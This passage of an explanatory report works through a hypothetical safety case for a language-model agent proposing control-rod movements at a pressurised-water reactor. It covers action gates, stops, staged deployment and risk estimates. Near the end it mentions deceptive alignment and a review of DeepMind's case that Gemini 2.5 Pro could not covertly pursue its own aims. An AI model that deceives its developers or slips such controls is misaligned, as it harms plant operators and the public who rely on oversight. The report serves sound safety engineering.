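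For a control agent, the detail of the reforms matters more than their speed. The proposed rule would drop the requirement to analyse accidents in which a control rod shoots out of the core or drops, and would let applicants propose a different accident to analyse for their reactivity controls. This may be sensible for a design in which such an accident cannot happen. But a safety case that puts little trust in the language model has to rely heavily on the analysis of what the rods can do, so an operator who used the change might have to do that analysis anyway before letting an agent control them.

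## A worked safety case for one limited use

Suppose the operator of a pressurised-water reactor wants a language model to propose rod movements for planned power changes. There is no known published safety case for this use, so the plant and its limits are hypothetical, but the error rates and trip rates come from published work.

### The permitted use and the top claim

The rods and the temperature feedback match those of the simulated core in the earlier example, so one step of a bank changes power by about 1.7 percentage points. At most once a day, the crew may ask the agent to propose one movement of one bank, to change power by up to 5 points between 85% and 100%. A licensed operator checks the proposal and moves the rods. Hard stops keep the bank within three steps of its starting position. The permission covers one version of the model at one reactor for one 18-month fuel cycle.

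The crew may not use the agent in these states:

- startup, shutdown or any power below 85%;
- the two days after a larger power change, while xenon is still settling;
- any change to the boron concentration, or any power channel or rod-position indicator out of service;
- a dropped, stuck or misaligned rod, or any alarm that calls for an abnormal or emergency procedure;
- a bank position, fuel age or boron level outside the tested range.

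The last exclusion is the most restrictive, because Lee and colleagues ran their main test from a single starting state, which a real reactor might pass through only a few times in a fuel cycle. The case therefore needs a successor model, tested across the range of bank positions, boron levels and fuel ages expected at the plant.

The top claim is that, within these limits, no proposal from the agent can raise power above 110%, and any risk the agent adds is very small and as low as reasonably practicable. The 110% claim depends on the stops. Even with strong rods and weak feedback, three steps add at most 7.5 percentage points, so a reactor that starts at 100% cannot exceed 107.5%.

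The "reasonably practicable" part is harder to defend, because the plant already has a conventional controller that can make these changes. The operator has to name a benefit, such as fewer planning mistakes or less boron to process as waste, and show that a conventional program could not provide it just as well. Otherwise, the reasonable way to reduce the risk is to leave the agent out.

### Seven supporting claims

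| Subject | Claim | Evidence required | Strongest defeater | Evidence today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | At most 1 in 1,000 proposals would cause a severe excursion | 2,995 clean tests that follow the plant's operational profile | Large errors return from untested rod positions | Tests in one simulated core, from two starting positions |
| Action gate | It blocks every movement of more than three steps and every request in an excluded state | A proof of the range check and a test of each exclusion | The gate and the agent read the same faulty sensor | Methods exist, but no published gate for this use |
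| Fallback controller | Automatic rod control takes over safely when the agent is late, rejected or off | Handover tests across the permitted range | Xenon is already moving power at handover | Decades for the controller, none for the handover |
| Protection system | It fails on at most 1 in 10,000 demands, whatever the agent has done | Test records and an analysis of all shared equipment | A shared sensor, power supply or network | Substantial, but only for faults in the existing analysis |
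| Operators | Crews stop at least 9 in 10 bad proposals | Crews catch all of 29 planted bad proposals | Crews check less as the agent improves | None for this task |
| Security | No message can change the agent's permissions, the limits or the sensors | Failed attempts at each forbidden action, and independent attack tests | A wrong setting connects the agent to another network | Partial, from one-way links like PUR-1's |
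| Change control | Only the tested version can send proposals | A hash check at every start and a stored set of tests | Someone changes a part that nobody thought relevant | Techniques exist, but are hard to apply to a model on a supplier's servers |

The evidence is weakest for the agent and the operators, so the case should depend on them least. The stops would still hold power below 110% if the agent's claim were false, and the gate would still block a five-step withdrawal if the operators approved everything.

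Some of these defeaters can be fixed. The gate can use a different power channel from the agent, and the plant can run its own copy of the model. There is no similar fix for the operators' declining attention, so the safety case should acknowledge that defeater as unresolved and give the operators no credit in the risk calculation until drills have measured how many bad proposals they catch.

### The yearly risk

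At one command a day, the agent issues 365 a year. The 0.15% upper bound from 2,000 failure-free runs then allows up to

365 · 0.0015 ≈ 0.55

severe excursions a year. Suppose that each one calls on the protection system, which fails independently on 1 in 10,000 demands. The table repeats the calculation with the 1.8% rate that the rod-command model showed from its mirrored start.

| | 0.15% bound | 1.8% rate |
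|---|---|---|
| Severe excursions a year | 0.55 | 6.6 |
| Unprotected excursions a year | 5.5 in 100,000 | 6.6 in 10,000 |
| Average time between unprotected excursions | 18,000 years | 1,500 years |

The 0.15% in one column is an upper bound on a rate that might be zero, whereas the 1.8% in the other is an observed rate. The upper bound for the 1.8% is about 2.4%, which would allow nearly nine severe excursions a year.

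The middle figures can be compared with published trip rates. Johnson and Ma (2023), in *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, counted automatic and manual unplanned reactor trips. Their main category, general transients, covers trips whose cause did not directly impair the removal of decay heat. US pressurised-water reactors averaged 0.43 of these per year of operation from 2016 to 2020, and 0.37 in 2022. If every severe excursion caused a trip, an agent at the 0.15% bound would raise the rate from 0.43 to 0.98, slightly above the 1988–2022 average of 0.95. The agent could therefore cancel much of the improvement these plants have made since the 1980s. At 1.8%, the agent alone would cause trips at about 15 times the 2016–2020 average rate.

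The NRC also tracks each plant's unplanned scrams (rapid shutdowns) per 7,000 hours of critical operation. A typical plant with the 1.8% agent would score about 5.6, and a score above 3 has long been enough to trigger extra inspections.

Regulators' risk targets concern damage and radiation doses, so comparing the agent with a core-damage target also requires the fraction of unprotected excursions that damage the core. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 treats an increase in core-damage frequency below 1 in a million per year as very small, and the agency does not normally consider changes that add more than 1 in 100,000 per year. With the 0.15% bound, the agent would stay below 1 in 100,000 only if fewer than about 1 in 5 unprotected excursions damaged the core, and below 1 in a million only if fewer than 1 in 55 did. At 1.8%, those fractions are 1 in 66 and 1 in 660.

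ONR's safety assessment principles set targets for the whole facility. For accidents that would give someone off site more than 1,000 millisieverts, enough to cause radiation sickness, the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year and the objective is 1 in a million. The figure of 6.6 in 10,000 would exceed that limit if every unprotected excursion led to such a release. That is very unlikely, partly because many severe excursions would leave power too low rather than too high.

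### Which assumptions carry the result

The next table starts from the 0.15% bound and changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Unprotected excursions per million years |
|---|---|
| None | 55 |
| Only 1 in 10 severe excursions calls on the protection system | 5.5 |
| The gate and the operators together stop 9 in 10 | 5.5 |
| The plant is in an excluded state, unnoticed, for 1 in 200 commands | 240 |
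| 95% of requests are for small changes, so the bound is 0.75% | 270 |
| The agent issues ten commands a day | 550 |
| The protection system fails on 1 in 1,000 demands | 550 |
| 1 in 1,000 severe excursions comes from a fault that also disables protection | 600 |
| The severe-excursion rate is 1.8% | 660 |

A shared fault that causes only one excursion in a thousand worsens the result nearly as much as a twelvefold rise in the agent's error rate. An operator with a limited budget might therefore do better to trace cables and sensors than to run another 20,000 simulations.

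The 1 in 10,000 figure is also an assumption. Liu, Ma and Lane, of Idaho National Laboratory and the NRC, write that the reliability of digital control and protection equipment is still hard to quantify because operating experience is limited, analysts classify failures inconsistently, and the usual risk models poorly represent the links between hardware and software. A plant with older, hardwired protection may have better grounds for the figure.

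The row about excluded states uses the rule of Kläs and colleagues that a learned component always fails outside its tested scope. In their road-sign example, the probability of leaving that scope rises with time because streets and signs change after the test. A nuclear plant also changes as the reactor's fuel burns up and technicians replace instruments, so the safety case needs an expiry date even if nobody changes the model.

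With the stops in place, most of this calculation matters less, because even a severe excursion would stay below 110%. The safety argument then depends on the measured rod worth and the strength of the stops. The calculation mainly shows how much protection the plant would lose if the stops failed or somebody set them in the wrong place.

### From offline advice to limited automatic control

The operator should work up to the permitted use gradually. The agent could gain authority in four stages, the third of which is the permitted use, making proposals to the crew. The fourth stage goes beyond that use and would need a new top claim.

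| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Conditions that stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Offline advice: engineers give the agent recorded requests and simulate its answers | A fixed version of the model, and a simulator that engineers have compared with plant data | A severe excursion in the tests, until engineers explain it and start a new set |
| Shadow operation: the agent runs on live data and the crew does not see its output | 2,995 clean simulated tests, and proof that the agent cannot reach plant equipment | Any outgoing connection, or a simulator error above 2% on the crew's own movements |
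| Proposals: a licensed operator approves and carries out each movement | 299 shadow proposals without a gate rejection, 29 planted errors caught, and any regulatory approval required | Three rejections in 100 proposals, a final power more than 5% from the prediction, or typical approval times too short for a real check |
| Limited automatic control: an accepted command moves one bank within the stops | A full fuel cycle of proposals, 59 successful takeover drills, and a settled legal basis | Any trip or failed takeover involving the agent, or any movement that the gate did not authorise |

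At one planned change a day, collecting 299 shadow proposals takes about ten months. Collecting 2,995 would take more than eight years, so live experience cannot support the 1 in 1,000 claim on its own, and the plant has to keep relying on its simulator to support it.

The plant stops the agent when three or more proposals in a batch of 100 are rejected. If the true rejection rate is 1%, this rule stops a good agent without cause in 8% of batches. If the rate has risen to 5%, the rule detects the change in 88% of batches. Reactor trips are too rare to serve as the main warning, because at 0.55 a year the plant would wait almost two years, on average, for the first one.

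When a stop condition occurs, the crew switches the agent off and uses the existing controls. The agent then returns to the earlier stage that tests whatever went wrong. For instance, if it wrongly predicts final power, it goes back to shadow operation until engineers know whether the model, the simulator or a sensor caused the error.

Several events should also reopen the case when nothing has gone wrong:

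- a new version of the model, its instructions or the gate;
- refuelling, or a measured rod worth outside the range assumed for the stops;
- a replaced sensor or a change to the network;
- a serious incident at another site that uses the same model;
- a change in the crew's work, such as fewer manual rod movements.

The plant has to reopen the safety case at each refuelling, every 18 months, even if nothing else changes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls it an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes as fast as frontier AI. A plant can avoid much of this problem by keeping one version of the model for a whole fuel cycle, but the supplier may have replaced that version several times by the end.

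### The nuclear-site robot

The closest published precedent is a hypothetical safety case in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023). In it, a robot surveys a pond that holds spent nuclear fuel under more than ten metres of water. The case focuses on a collision with the pond or its contents, which Anderson and Dennis expect to cause a radiation dose below 2 millisieverts. ONR and Sellafield, the company that runs Britain's largest nuclear site, commented on the case.

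Anderson and Dennis give two ways to prevent a collision. One is a ring of "cat's whiskers" around the robot. If a whisker touches something, it presses a small switch, which opens a relay and cuts power to the propellers. This is crude, because a smarter robot could have steered away. But engineers can estimate the failure probability of switches and relays, and Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that a site could use the method now.

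The other way lets the robot take evasive action. An image classifier and an independent collision sensor both look for obstacles. If either gives a warning, a program of explicit rules chooses the manoeuvre. Engineers would verify these rules by model checking, in which software explores every state the program can reach and looks for one that breaks a requirement. A timer would stop the robot if the program took too long. Anderson and Dennis judged in 2023 that the tools for this were not yet ready, because the best ones were academic software that depended on Java.

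Neither method includes a safety claim for the machine-learning parts, and the rod case likewise includes none for its language model. The robot case does include a modest claim about how rarely the robot will trigger its guard, because frequent stops would wear out the switches and tempt people to disable them. The limit on gate rejections at the reactor has the same purpose.

A safety case is much harder to make for the reactor than for the robot. A robot that loses power drifts to a halt, but xenon can keep changing a reactor's power for hours while the rods stay still, so the reactor needs a fallback controller as well as a guard. The possible harm is also far greater. Anderson and Dennis assume that an earlier study of the options has shown that the site needs an autonomous robot, but nobody has shown that a reactor with a working rod controller needs a language model.

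Several parts of the robot case are placeholders, because the robot does not exist and has no test records. Most of the evidence for the rod case is also made up of placeholders. Such an exercise can show what evidence a plant would need, but not that anyone could obtain it.

### Templates and outside review

Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, has produced the most detailed of the recent templates. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and sorts their claims, arguments and evidence into types. Two of the claim types fit the rod case closely. An actuation-limited claim is that the AI system cannot send commands directly to equipment, which is true here until the fourth stage. An envelope-constrained claim is that the system is safe within tested limits and that something moves it to a safe state when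 it leaves them.

They also separate limits that the designers impose from limits in the model's own behaviour, such as a trained tendency to refuse. A refusal by a filter outside the model counts as an imposed limit. The distinction is useful at a plant because evidence for a hard stop still holds after the model is retrained, while evidence for a tendency to refuse may not.

Their review found three common weaknesses. Many cases compare a system with a baseline without establishing that the baseline was safe, many set no minimum standard for their evidence, and at most a tenth of the studies connect their claims to monitoring after deployment. The stages and stop conditions above are meant to address the last weakness.

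Some of the template's examples would be dangerous to copy at a reactor. In one, the argument that a new version of a language model is safe is that it meets or exceeds the safety benchmarks of earlier versions that people have used without trouble. The new severe excursions of the two-position rod-command model show how that inference can fail. Another example compares a risk score of 0.18 with a threshold of 0.25, and neither number has a unit. A plant needs risk stated in something an engineer can count, such as excursions per year.

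Most templates for frontier models deal with other dangers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), for example, applies methods from established safety engineering to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and to the risk that a model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A plant could use such a case from its supplier as evidence for the security claim, but it would have to write the rest of its own safety case.

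An outside review found gaps in a finished safety case. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six people spent about four person-months reviewing Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. They praised the clear structure and the published tests. But the case did not define severe harm, describe the system it covered in enough detail, or explain which staff would use the model and for what.

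The reviewers also disputed a central premise, that an AI system would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million without any stealth. The software had access to a privileged system, and the ordinary controls failed. A rod agent could cause harm in the same way, through an unintentional error that passes every check.

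The review recommends that outsiders work out for themselves how harm could occur and then compare their analysis with the developer's. At the reactor, a reviewer doing this might notice that the crew resets the stops for each movement, so the bank could still creep deeper over several weeks. The stops therefore need to be paired with a limit on the bank's total position, which a reviewer who began with the operator's list of hazards might have missed.

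### Testing whether anyone understands the case

The seven-row table above looks orderly, but a language model could produce fifty like it in an afternoon. Bloomfield warns that tidy documents can hide poor understanding, and points to the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people tend to believe they understand a mechanism until someone asks them to explain it step by step. A manager who has read about the three-step stops in four documents may feel sure that the stops work but not know what happens if a colleague dilutes the boron.

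Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, turn the warning into a method. The person who makes the decision has to show that they can reason through the case, explain it, predict how it would respond to a change, challenge it, and say how it would need revising. For the rod case, a reviewer could set tasks like these:

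- Explain from memory, without software, why the agent cannot raise power above 110%.
- Predict the yearly figure if 1 in 1,000 excursions also disables the protection system.
- Find the flaw in a fluent machine-written argument that the gate, the operator and an advisory display each miss 1 bad proposal in 10, and so together miss 1 in 1,000. (All three use the same power reading.)
- Decide what must change if measurements show that the rods are 30% stronger than predicted.

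In the last task, the stops still work, though it is tempting to answer that they don't. With weak feedback as well, three steps would add about 8.1 points, so power would stay below 110%, but the margin would shrink to less than 2 points.

Nobody can understand every part of such a case, so Barrett and colleagues ask decision makers to keep a register of what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. A manager may not know how the language model chooses a number, but if the stops are sound, the 110% claim does not depend on that knowledge. The claim does depend on the feedback estimate behind the stops, so a manager who does not understand the estimate must learn it, give good reasons for trusting the reactor physicist who does, or decline to approve the agent.

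The method also includes questions for cases that seem too polished, such as whether the argument holds only because its writers narrowed the boundary of the system. The rod case is open to this criticism because its list of excluded states removes nearly everything difficult about running a reactor. The argument is also only as good as the crew's ability to notice that the plant has entered one of those states.

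Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios, one about a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code. They found that the method changed the decision and the system design as well as the safety case. They also wrote tests for decision makers but have not yet given them to anyone, so there is no evidence that people who pass make better decisions.

A plant's operator could estimate how many errors a review misses by inserting known errors in the safety case beforehand. If reviewers found 15 of 20 inserted errors and 12 real ones, about four real errors would probably remain, provided that the real ones were no harder to find.
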